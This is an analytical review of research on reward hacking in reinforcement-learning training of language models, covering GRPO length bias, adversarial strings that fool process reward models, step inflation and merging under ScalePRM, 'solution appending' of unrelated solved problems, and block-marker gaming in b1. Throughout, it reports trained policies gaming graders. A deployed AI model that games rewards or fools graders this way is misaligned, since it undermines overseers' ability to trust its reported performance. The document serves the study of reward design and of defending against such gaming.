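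Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant and doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Answers got longer under both at first. After the reward started to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks.

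It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. This fits the theory, although hard problems may produce long wrong answers under any method. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the effect in GRPO "not very significant", because the effects from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that leaves out whole answers when the policy's probabilities for them have changed too much. This removes more wrong answers than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers outweighs the opposing effect and answers get shorter.

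*Cliff* (2026) goes further, arguing that a policy can't exploit length under GRPO at all. Its analysis finds a net push towards longer answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer on average than the wrong ones. But it seems to give every token in a group equal weight, which the division by $|o_i|$ prevents. Both results can be right if they describe different versions of GRPO.

GRPO treats the whole answer as one unit of credit, so the only boundary the policy can move is the answer's end. A longer wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, but, as in PURE's one-step failure, the strength of the update depends on a count that the policy can influence.

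### Fooling the grader without moving the boundaries

A policy can get high scores from a PRM without a favorable division into steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen families with three kinds of pressure.

The first tests used edited versions of existing solutions. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, usually changed the score by less than 0.1. Adding an unfounded assumption should have lowered the score a lot, but the 7B Skywork model lowered it by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen model lowered it by 0.78 on average but missed many individual cases.

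They then searched for strings of tokens to raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the smaller Skywork model's average from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions that the search hadn't used. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell. Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen's average didn't rise because they used its lowest step score as the reward, so raising one step's score lowered others.

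In the last test, they used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what earned the reward, they had the trained policy answer problems from the 2025 competition and reworded its answers without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

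Line breaks are an unlikely explanation for the Skywork result. The reward was the PRM's score for the last step, not a sum or average over steps. That score depends on everything before it, but moving the earlier line breaks should have made little difference. The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a small model could solve almost none of these problems to begin with. The rewording test avoids this problem because it compares scores for different wordings of the same mathematics.

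With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." PURE's PRM-only runs ended very similarly, with the response "Thank you.", and both rewards were based on the lowest step score. Using the lowest score seemed to protect Qwen from adversarial strings, but it didn't prevent the policy from earning full reward by leaving out the mathematics.

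## ScalePRM: splitting and merging steps to raise the score

The most direct published evidence of boundary gaming comes from Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) in *SPARK*, whose method is also called ScalePRM. They trained one policy with several rewards, all built from the same grader's judgments. Under two of the rewards, the policy divided its work into more and more steps, and under another it put the whole answer into a single step.

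The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, marks its own steps. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 113,000 math problems whose solutions enclose each step in a pair of tags, so that the grader could tell the steps apart. During reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 answers to each problem and could place the tags anywhere. The grader is a generative PRM, which writes its judgments as text rather than giving a number. For each step it writes a short explanation and then "correct" or "incorrect", and it ends with a Yes or No on the whole answer. It is not given the true answer. Its training examples came from a larger model that checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The grader scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was good for its size, but it still made many mistakes.

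### Four rewards from one grader

All four rewards use the final verdict $y$, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Process-Aware, the simplest, uses nothing else. Step-Augmented mixes the verdict with the share of steps that the grader marks correct. If it marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct, the reward is

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

Selective Advantage starts from an answer's advantage under Process-Aware and applies it only to some steps. Steps marked correct receive it if it is positive, and steps marked incorrect receive it if it is negative. Every other step gets zero. Global Step-Reward adds 0.8 times the Process-Aware advantage to 0.2 times a separate advantage computed from the step judgments.

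| Reward | Average accuracy | Number of steps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Process-Aware | 41.13% | No change reported |
| Step-Augmented | Lowest of the four | Rose |
| Selective Advantage | 44.0% | Rose, without step penalties |
| Global Step-Reward | 41.19% | Fell to one, without step penalties |

The accuracies are averages over MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On the same tests, training with true answers reached 38%, and training with random rewards stayed at 29.67%. The paper's better-known figure, 47.4%, is for Process-Aware on six benchmarks.

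The differences between the rewards are uncertain, because the paper's main results give Process-Aware an average of 45.1% on these same three tests. The two sets of figures probably come from different evaluations or different saved versions of the policy. Selective Advantage's lead of about three points is smaller than that discrepancy. It is also unclear whether the 44.0% comes from a run with step penalties. It probably does, because the reward rose in the unpenalised Selective Advantage run, whereas the paper's comparison of reward curves shows a steady rise only for Step-Augmented.

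### Splitting to raise a fraction

Rahman and colleagues call the growth in the number of steps "step inflation." It raises the Step-Augmented reward for the same reason that dividing the six arithmetic operations most finely gave the highest mean. If a hypothetical answer has 19 steps and two are wrong, the fraction of correct steps is 17/19, or 0.895. If the policy divides the correct work more finely and gets 39 steps, the fraction rises to 37/39, or 0.949, and the reward rises by 0.4 × 0.054, or about 0.022.

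This difference is small next to the 0.6 that depends on the verdict, but GRPO can amplify it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem get the verdict No, each has two steps marked wrong, and eight of them have 19 steps while the other eight have 39. The rewards are 0.358 and 0.379, with a standard deviation of 0.0108. The advantages are then −1 for the answers with 19 steps and +1 for those with 39. Process-Aware would produce the same advantages in a group with eight wrong answers and eight right ones, so GRPO reinforces splitting steps in the first group as strongly as it would reinforce solving the problem in the second.

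The weight of 0.4 has no effect in such a group, because even a weight of 0.01 would shrink the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, leaving the advantages at −1 and +1. If half the verdicts were Yes, spread evenly over short and long answers, the standard deviation would be about 0.3. The extra steps would then change the advantage by only about ±0.04, compared with ±1 for the verdict. The problem is therefore mostly in groups where all the verdicts agree, particularly where they are all No, because answers judged correct usually have no wrong steps to dilute. Process-Aware gives no update for these groups. Step-Augmented gives one that is partly useful, since an answer with one wrong step also scores higher than an answer with five.

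The verifier may add to the incentive by how it grades the steps after a mistake. In a sample verification in the paper's appendix, it marks a mistaken step and the next two as incorrect. With such a verifier, a policy would score higher by splitting the work before a mistake into more steps and merging the work after it into fewer. But it can't plan this reliably, because it writes the early steps before it makes the mistake. A general habit of writing small steps is easier to learn, and it doesn't lower the score when the answer has no errors.

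That may explain the paper's one real example, which is otherwise a strange illustration. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases $b$ above 9 in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 at training step 270. Converting the two numbers to base 10 took two steps in the earlier answer and about nine in the later one, including one to state that $17_b$ is a number in base $b$ and another to state that $97_b$ is too. Both answers reach the correct sum, 70.

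The extra steps did not raise the score in this case. The earlier answer contains no mistakes, so its fraction should already have been 1. The later answer wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 at step 29, then rules it out two steps later. If the grader noticed the mistake, the fraction fell to 38/39. The two answers show that the policy's behavior changed, but evidence that the change raised the score has to come from the training curves.

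In those curves, reward and average step count rise together under Step-Augmented, which also had the worst accuracy of the four. This fits boundary gaming well but doesn't show how much of the rise in reward came from splitting. Splitting can add at most 0.4 times the share of steps initially marked wrong. If a fifth were marked wrong, it could add at most 0.08, and any further increase would have to come from fewer errors or more Yes verdicts. Plotting the fraction and the verdict separately would settle this.

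### Inflation without a fraction

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found step inflation with a different reward. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, numbers its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and they use a PRM to find the first wrong step. A correct answer earns 1. In a wrong answer, each token before the first wrong step earns 0.5, and all tokens from that step on earn 0.

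Where the steps are cut affects the credit, even though no formula here divides by the number of steps. If the first mistake in a wrong answer comes at token 390 and each step is 200 tokens long, the mistake falls in the second step and only the first 200 tokens earn credit. If each step is 20 tokens long, the first 380 tokens earn credit. The number of steps grew substantially during training. In a published pair of answers to the same algebra problem, a policy trained this way took 26 steps, and one trained with a corrected reward took four.

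This is a milder kind of gaming than inflating a fraction. The additional 180 tokens in the example are correct, and finer steps let the grader locate the mistake more precisely, which is what the reward was supposed to do. Accuracy didn't suffer much either. The policy with inflated steps averaged 34.4% over eight benchmarks, compared with 33.7% for GRPO with final answers only. But the answers became verbose, and a wrong answer could earn more credit without getting closer to a solution.

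Liu, Yu and colleagues had also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it can take extreme values once credit is no longer all or nothing. The number of steps still grew, so inflation doesn't depend on the division, though the division can make it much stronger under Step-Augmented.

### When the grader stops finding errors

Selective Advantage has no fraction for the policy to inflate, but without step penalties its step count grew even more sharply than under Step-Augmented. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which struggled with long answers and marked only a few of their steps incorrect. They add that most steps then keep their advantage, so the method is no longer selective.

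Under the paper's formula, that is true only of answers with a positive advantage. In an answer with a negative advantage, a step marked correct gets zero, so an error the grader misses goes unpunished. Suppose a failed answer has an advantage of −0.58 and 20 steps of equal length, and the grader marks five of them wrong. A quarter of the tokens get the penalty, and the average advantage per token is −0.145. If the policy instead writes 40 steps of equal length and the grader marks only two wrong, one token in twenty gets the penalty and the average is −0.029. A successful answer keeps its positive advantage on nearly every token at either length. Training would then favor long answers because they are penalized less when they fail.

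The training reward also rose. It depends only on the final verdict, which the grader writes after judging the steps, and a grader that finds few wrong steps is probably more likely to finish with Yes. If so, the policy was fooling the grader in the ordinary way, by changing the number of steps.

It is also boundary gaming only if the tags caused the grader to fail. The grader has to write an explanation for every tagged step, so 40 short steps may have overloaded it where the same text in ten steps would not have. But the answers may have become too long to check however they were divided. Regrading the late answers with some of their tags removed would separate the two explanations, but the paper has no such test.

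### Why one reward produced single-step answers

Under Global Step-Reward, the policy learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of tags, which Rahman and colleagues call step reduction. The reward formula comes from *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains a policy and its grader together. A step marked correct receives $+1/K$ and a step marked incorrect receives $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the answer. Zha and colleagues divided by $K$ to remove any preference about the number of steps. The formula alone does this for a flawless answer, which receives a total of 1 whether it has one step or ten.

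The preference comes back when the software normalises these rewards over all the steps in the group and adds them up, as DeepSeekMath's process version of GRPO does. If the step rewards in the group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the first token of an answer with $K$ correct steps gets

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1/K-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1-K\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Each additional step costs $\mu/\sigma$, much as the step-level baseline in PURE charged for every step.

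A group of two flawless answers, one with a single step and the other with nine, shows how large the effect can be. The pooled rewards are 1 and nine copies of 1/9, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.267. The single-step answer gets (1 − 0.2)/0.267, or +3, while the first token of the nine-step answer gets (1 − 1.8)/0.267, or −3. Both answers have the same verdict, so the rest of the formula contributes nothing. After the weight of 0.2 is applied, the first tokens get +0.6 and −0.6, so training makes the nine-step answer less likely because of its tags.

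Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to a single step earning a perfect 1/1 while several steps earn diluted rewards. That can't be the whole reason, because the diluted rewards add up to the same total. Subtracting the mean creates the difference between the two answers.

The formula also predicts that a negative $\mu$ reverses the preference for merging, as with PURE's baseline. Keeping the tags also helps when some steps are wrong. An answer with four of six steps correct scores 4/6 − 2/6, or +0.33, but a grader that treats all six as one step would probably mark it wrong and give −1. Merging is best for a policy that is already right most of the time, or whose mistakes the grader tends to miss. Perhaps this is why the collapse came only after an initial period of training.

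Zha and colleagues got good results with the same step formula. Adding their method to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%. A sample answer in their paper has 17 tagged steps. Their setup differed in ways that should have limited the problem. Most of the reward came from true answers, and the grader kept learning along with the policy. They also reduced the weight of the step part from 0.1 to 0.001 over training, and kept it low partly to guard against reward hacking. At the final weight, the difference of 6 between the two answers above would shrink to 0.006.

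### Opposite directions with the same policy

Step counts can change during training for reasons other than the step reward. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) split answers at a heading marker that their policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already used in about 98% of its answers. After training with rewards for partial progress, many answers had only one marker or none. They attribute this mainly to a rule that gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit. A related model trained without the rule kept its markers much more often. Because the model and the rule both changed, this comparison can't isolate the rule's effect, but the explanation is plausible. Their formula credits most segments with the change in score since the previous one, and the credits in an answer always add up to zero, so there is no fixed penalty per step like the one in Global Step-Reward.

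A length limit is a less likely explanation for the single-step answers that Rahman and colleagues found. All their runs used the same policy, training problems, grader and 2,048-token limit, yet the number of steps rose under two of the rewards. A general tendency to write longer or shorter answers could account for a change in one direction, but not for opposite changes that depend on the reward. The directions also match what the formulas predict. This pattern is much stronger evidence than any individual transcript.

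The case still has gaps. The evidence for splitting and merging consists mostly of step counts and reward curves, with one pair of answers to illustrate inflation and no printed example of a single-step answer. Nobody rescored early and late answers with the same fixed boundaries. All the problems were mathematical. The policy, the grader and the model that produced the grader's training examples all belong to the Qwen family, as do the policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues trained. A model from another family might vary its tags less to begin with, and then training would have little to select from. (Block markers seem to have the same weakness, since *Break the Block* (2026) reports that a model added needless ones when nothing controlled their number.)

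### Appended problems

The most damaging failure in the paper had little to do with steps. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the grader's verdict without checking the answer's format, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one it could solve, which they call solution appending. In the published example, the task is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The policy answers 2.5, but the correct answer is 204. It then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2 and repeats that exercise. The grader gave the response a reward of 1.

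With the two graders that judge steps, the reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero. The third grader, which gives a single verdict without judging steps, worked until about training step 400, then failed suddenly.

Under the definition used here, solution appending is reward hacking without boundary gaming, because the gain came from new text and dividing the original attempt differently would not have earned it. The run with the grader that ignores steps supports this, since the policy had no step scores to exploit there. The grader also clearly erred in accepting a matrix product as the solution to a problem about walking. Solution appending could still be called boundary gaming on the grounds that the graded unit is the whole response, which the policy extended beyond the answer to the problem. Cutting the response at the first answer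 would also have removed the reward.

### Format rules and step penalties

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending with three format rules. A response must contain exactly one tagged answer and exactly one boxed result, and nothing may follow the answer. A response that breaks any rule gets zero. The evidence that this works is good, because the runs without the rules collapsed and the run that produced the 47.4% average used them. The rules did nothing to limit inflation, however, because they allow any number of steps before the answer. The policy that went from 19 steps to 39 was trained with them, and all its extra steps came before the answer.

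The paper describes two of the failures as happening "without step penalties", which implies that penalties prevented them, but it doesn't give the penalties' formula or size, or compare accuracy with and without them. They can't have been a simple per-step penalty in both cases, because that would discourage splitting under Selective Advantage but speed up the collapse under Global Step-Reward, where the policy already had too few steps. A target range for the number of steps could work for both, although a fixed range would penalise some legitimate answers to problems that need unusually many or few steps.

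Another option is to limit how much a policy can gain from extra steps. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a policy whose reward included 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, with nothing more for a fourth. On 1,319 grade-school problems, the policy wrote about six lines on average. Its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones (6.47 vs. 5.51) and a higher share of lines with arithmetic. There was no sign that it added empty lines to reach the threshold. This is mildly reassuring, though comparing the policy's behavior before and after training would better test whether the reward had changed it.

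Liu, Yu and colleagues' remedy is to withhold credit from the last stretch of correct text before the first wrong step, so that small steps created just before a mistake usually earn nothing. The stretch is as long as the problem statement. With this change, the number of steps stayed roughly stable, and average accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. Withholding a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and withholding a tenth of the answer's length gave 34.5%, so the benefit depends on the length, which they chose by trial. The method still relies on step markers that the policy writes itself, which they list as a limitation.

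## b1: a model that marks its own blocks

With PURE and ScalePRM, step boundaries affected only how the software scored an answer. In b1, a training method that *Break the Block* introduced at ICML 2026, boundaries also affect how the model writes. The policy decides where each block of its answer ends, and these blocks affect its reward and determine which tokens it works on together. Moving a boundary can therefore raise the reward without improving the answer, but it can also make the answer better.

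### Writing in blocks

b1 is for diffusion language models. An ordinary language model writes one token after another. A diffusion model starts from a row of masks, which are placeholders for tokens it hasn't chosen yet, and replaces them over many rounds of prediction called denoising steps. Most of these models divide the answer into blocks of a fixed size, often 32 tokens. They finish one block before starting the next, but fill in the tokens within a block in parallel.

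The best block size seems to depend on the task. In *Block-R1*, a follow-up by the team that developed b1, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026) looked for the size at which a stronger model outscored a weaker one by the most. This was often 4 or 8 tokens in Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers, and usually 64 or 128 in Sudoku.

A fixed boundary can also fall in the middle of a calculation. In one wrong Countdown answer, one split the subtraction 71 − 66, and the model's predictions for nearby tokens were unusually uncertain.

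With b1, the model ends a block by writing the marker `\block`. The software first treats all the unwritten text as one block. When a marker appears during denoising, the block ends there and the next one starts right after.

### Rewards for falling entropy and for more blocks

b1 adds two rewards to the usual ones for correct answers and proper formatting. One depends on the mean token entropy of each block. If an answer has $K$ blocks with mean entropies $H_1,\dots,H_K$, this reward is

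$$R_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\mathbb{1}[H_{k-1} > H_k],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the later block has the lower entropy. *Break the Block* calls a steady fall "monotonic entropy descent". The idea came from answers to MATH-500 problems in fixed blocks, where entropy tended to fall steadily in correct answers and to fluctuate in wrong ones.

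The other reward is for the number of blocks:

$$R_{\text{ind}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\log(K+1)}{\log(K_{\text{target}}+1)}\right),$$

with a target of 10. One block earns 0.29, three earn 0.58, and ten or more earn 1. Each additional block is worth less than the one before, and the eleventh is worth nothing.

All the rewards have a weight of 1, which makes the two boundary rewards surprisingly large. A correct Countdown answer earns 1, and an answer that uses the right numbers but misses the target earns 0.1. A wrong answer of this kind with ten blocks of steadily falling entropy would earn 2.1. A correct answer in three blocks whose entropy never falls would earn 1.58, so training would push the model toward the wrong one. The imbalance is smaller on GSM8K and MATH-500, where a correct result earns 2.

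The entropy reward also ignores how large each fall or rise is. Six blocks with entropies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 contain four falls and one rise, for a reward of 0.8, although the model is more uncertain in each of the last three blocks than in any of the first three. *Break the Block* proves that this reward and a measure based on the rank order of all the blocks are both highest exactly when entropy falls at every boundary. For the six blocks above, the rank measure is −0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers tried the simpler reward because they expected the rank measure to make training unstable.

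### Six tokens divided four ways

Suppose an answer has six tokens with entropies of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows what different divisions would earn.

| Tokens in each block | Mean entropies | Entropy reward | Count reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
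| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.55, 0.45, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Grouping the tokens in pairs puts a high-entropy token with a low-entropy one in each block, so the block averages fall smoothly and the entropy reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0. This is the scale effect from the geographers' maps. Moving the boundaries to make blocks of two, one and three tokens halves the reward, even though there are still three blocks, which is the zoning effect. The division in the last row has the highest possible sum.

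The two rewards partly conflict. When entropy drifts downward but is noisy, larger blocks average out the noise and make a steady fall from block to block more likely. With only two blocks, a single fall from the first to the second earns the full entropy reward. The count reward increases as blocks get smaller, until there are ten.

The example holds the entropies fixed, but in the real system they depend on the denoising state when the marker appears. If it appears early, many of the surrounding tokens are still masks, and the model will usually be less certain about what belongs there. Moving a marker can therefore change the entropies themselves as well as the way the software averages them. The marker also counts as the last token of its block, so a marker that the model is sure about lowers the block's average. (Training could also change the policy's certainty directly.)

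### Markers scattered through a sentence

*Break the Block* illustrates reward hacking with a short profit calculation. With a suitable limit on the number of blocks, the model puts one marker after each of two complete steps. With a target that is far too high, it puts markers around the numbers inside a step. With no control, "Step", "1", "value", "5000" and "5125" each become a separate block, and the subtraction that gives the profit is missing.

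The paper illustrates this in a table but doesn't report how often the model scattered markers, when in training this began, or what happened to accuracy. The table is good evidence that the researchers considered the problem real, but it can't show how serious it was.

The formula does give the policy an incentive to do this when the target is high. With a target of 100, ten blocks would score 0.52 and a hundred would score 1. A hundred blocks in a 256-token answer would leave room for only one or two tokens between markers. The incentive is more direct than in ScalePRM's step inflation, because here the formula rewards the number of blocks itself.

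The meaning of "no control" is less clear. The scattered markers more likely come from a count reward without a cap than from removing the count reward altogether, since a version of b1 without that reward did well on Countdown. However, the paper doesn't specify the formula.

The cap of ten removes the incentive to add an eleventh block, but the first ten still earn reward. Countdown problems in these tests have only three numbers, so a solution needs two operations, although the model may try several combinations first. An answer that needs three blocks can still gain 0.42 by using ten.

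### Fifty more correct answers

The best argument for letting the policy place the boundaries is that its answers improved. The b1 team trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, with the reinforcement learning algorithm from *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025). The model solved 101 of the 256 Countdown test problems (39.45%) with fixed blocks of 32 tokens, and 151 (58.98%) with b1. The gains on other tasks were smaller, from 78.85% to 80.82% on GSM8K and from 34.2% to 37.4% on MATH-500. b1 also improved the results of the three other training algorithms the team tried, on all four main benchmarks.

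A policy that had only learned to scatter markers would be unlikely to solve fifty more problems. Countdown also had the largest gain, even though gaming should have been able to do damage easily there, because its boundary rewards can add up to twice the reward for a correct answer. A policy that moves its boundaries may therefore be improving its work.

Part of the explanation may be that the boundary rewards stop mattering once most answers earn about the same amount from them. Their sum mostly levelled off within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy on Countdown peaked at step 2,100. The training algorithm, wd1, may also help. Tang and colleagues describe it as comparing each reward with the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so it avoids amplifying tiny differences, which GRPO can do.

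The size of the gain is doubtful, however. Tang and colleagues report 51.2% for their own algorithm on Countdown with the same base model and answer length, but the b1 team got only 39.45% when they reproduced it. Against the original figure, b1's lead shrinks from 19.5 points to 7.8. Longer training with fixed blocks can also improve results much more than b1 did. On Sudoku, Tang and colleagues raised their score from 25.2% to 76.4% by extending training from 5,000 to 12,500 steps, whereas b1 added about four points to its reproduced baseline. The b1 results come from the best saved version of each model, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

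Movable boundaries aren't necessary for high accuracy either. In *Block-R1*, Jiang and colleagues trained the same base model with StableDRL, another algorithm that uses fixed blocks, and it also reached 58.98% on Countdown. They then gave wd1 a block size for each training problem, chosen in advance by comparing a stronger and a weaker model. The policy had no influence over these sizes. Accuracy rose only from 39.45% to 42.58%, so a better overall block size probably explains little of b1's gain. Its ability to vary the size within an answer might matter more.

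### Which reward did the work

The b1 team also trained versions with only one of the two boundary rewards. The results on Countdown were:

| Blocks | Boundary rewards | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 39.45% | 101 |
| Learned | Count only | 44.14% | 113 |
| Learned | Entropy only | 55.86% | 143 |
| Learned | Both | 58.98% | 151 |

Most of the improvement comes with the entropy reward. When the count reward is added, the model solves eight more problems, a difference that could easily be chance. This is reassuring because the count reward is the easier one to earn by adding pointless markers.

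The comparison doesn't include a version with fixed blocks and the entropy reward. There, the policy could raise the reward by writing differently or becoming more certain, but not by moving a marker. If that version also solved about 150 problems, the movable boundaries would have contributed little, but if it stayed near 100, they would probably be essential.

In another test, the researchers replaced the entropy reward with three simpler ones. One rewarded low average entropy, whether or not entropy fell from block to block. A format reward favored more valid blocks, and a block-size reward favored shorter blocks.

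| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks | 34.2% | 78.9% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| b1, falling entropy | 37.4% | 80.8% | 32.3% | 35.8% |
| b1, low average entropy | 34.6% | 79.3% | 29.9% | 34.4% |
| b1, more blocks | 33.8% | 78.2% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| b1, shorter blocks | 34.4% | 79.4% | 30.5% | 33.2% |

The policy placed its own markers under all four rewards, but only the reward for falling entropy beat fixed blocks on all four tests. Rewarding more blocks gave slightly worse results on every test. The differences are small (1.8 points on HumanEval is three problems), so this is weak evidence of harm but fairly good evidence that extra blocks don't help by themselves. This comparison leaves out Countdown, where b1 gained most.

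The extra correct answers count in b1's favour however anyone divides them, but a higher entropy score alone does not. The scores and the accuracies don't rise together very closely. The researchers measured how consistently entropy fell on the rank scale, expressed in percent, so that 100 means a fall at every boundary and −100 a rise at every boundary. The averages were:

| Benchmark | Rank score, wd1 | Rank score, wd1 + b1 | Gain in accuracy |
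|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 59 | 63 | 19.5 points |
| GSM8K | 33 | 60 | 2.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 18 | 28 | 3.2 points |

The rank score rose most on GSM8K, where accuracy rose least. Accuracy was already high there and had less room to improve, but some of the rise in the score may come from better-placed markers. The two columns also score different kinds of blocks, since wd1 uses fixed blocks and b1 sets its own. Averaging the token entropies in b1's answers over fixed 32-token blocks would show how much of the rise came from where b1 places its block boundaries.

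### Falling entropy as a sign of a correct answer

Some independent evidence supports the idea that correct reasoning becomes steadily more certain. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested it in ordinary step-by-step answers. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes the method, which used 300 GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that writes from left to right. After each step, the researchers had the model finish the answer five times and measured how much the final results disagreed. When disagreement never rose by more than a tiny amount, the original answer was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% otherwise. The total fall in disagreement did not predict correctness.

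This supports b1's choice to reward the pattern rather than the size of the fall. But nearly a third of the answers with the favourable pattern were wrong, and nobody had trained the model to produce that pattern. The relationship between the pattern and correct answers could weaken once a policy earns reward for the pattern, as it did in Courty and Marschke's test of gaming.

The measure also depends less on boundaries than b1's does. The disagreement after a given piece of text doesn't depend on where the earlier cuts fell, whereas a block's mean entropy does. Cuts still matter a little because they determine where disagreement is checked. Merging two steps removes a check, which can hide a rise in disagreement but will almost never create one. A policy rewarded for this pattern would therefore have a reason to write fewer, longer steps.

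Block boundaries can also adapt to the text without a reward that the model could raise by moving them. *SemBlock* (2026) leaves a LLaDA model unchanged and trains small predictors to recognise the ends of labelled segments, such as reasoning steps or parts of a program. *Swordsman* (2026) places boundaries during decoding where entropy changes most sharply between neighbouring tokens. Comparing these methods directly with b1 on Countdown would show whether b1's gain depends on learning the boundaries through reward.

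## PRPO: grading segments cut where the model is uncertain

PRPO (Process Relative Policy Optimization) cuts each answer where the policy was least certain what to write next, rather than at markers the policy writes, and a PRM grades the pieces. The policy's predictions therefore determine which parts of an answer share a grade, which makes PRPO the closest published case to a policy that could game its reward by changing where it is uncertain. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy depended heavily on where the cuts fell, but did not measure whether the cuts moved during training.

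### From entropy peaks to advantages

Once an answer is complete, the software takes the five positions with the highest token entropy. It goes through them from left to right and drops any position fewer than ten tokens after the start of the answer or the last position it kept. Each remaining position begins a new segment, so an answer has at most six segments.

The procedure doesn't replace a dropped peak with the next highest. If all five peaks lie within ten tokens of each other, at most one cut remains. Of two close peaks, the software keeps the earlier one even if the later one is higher. If peaks fall 8 and 15 tokens into an answer, the software drops both, because the later one is too close to the earlier one, which is itself too close to the start.

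The PRM, an open model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gives each segment a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and every token in the segment gets

$$z = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289}.$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 becomes +1.38 and a score of 0.1 becomes −1.38. The software then adds an outcome term,

$$\beta = R - \bar{R},$$

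where $R$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for answers over 1,024 tokens, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over eight answers to the same problem. Like Dr. GRPO, PRPO doesn't divide this by the standard deviation. A token's advantage is $z + \beta$. If half the answers are correct and none is too long, a token in a segment that scores 0.9 gets +2.38 in a correct answer and +0.38 in a wrong one.

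### The same method with different cuts

To test PRPO's cuts, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 12,000 competition problems, using three ways of dividing its answers into segments, and then evaluated it on 500 other problems.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRPO, cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4% | 322 |
| PRPO, six equal segments | 29.8% | 149 |
| PRPO, five random cuts | 2.4% | 12 |
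| GRPO, no segments | 61.2% | 306 |

Before this training, the model solved 49.8% of the problems with four worked examples in its prompt. Training with random cuts therefore made the model much worse, leaving it almost unable to solve anything. The number of segments was about the same each time, so this is mostly a zoning effect, caused by where the cuts fell.

Ding and colleagues report one figure for each method, without repeated training runs or error bars, so PRPO's lead of 16 problems over GRPO could be chance. Its lead over other ways of using the same PRM is even smaller. Their own run of PURE reached 64.2%, and adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%. The gaps of 173 and 310 problems between the three kinds of cut are far too large to come from the choice of test problems. A single training run can also collapse by chance, but that is a less likely explanation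 because both alternatives did so badly.

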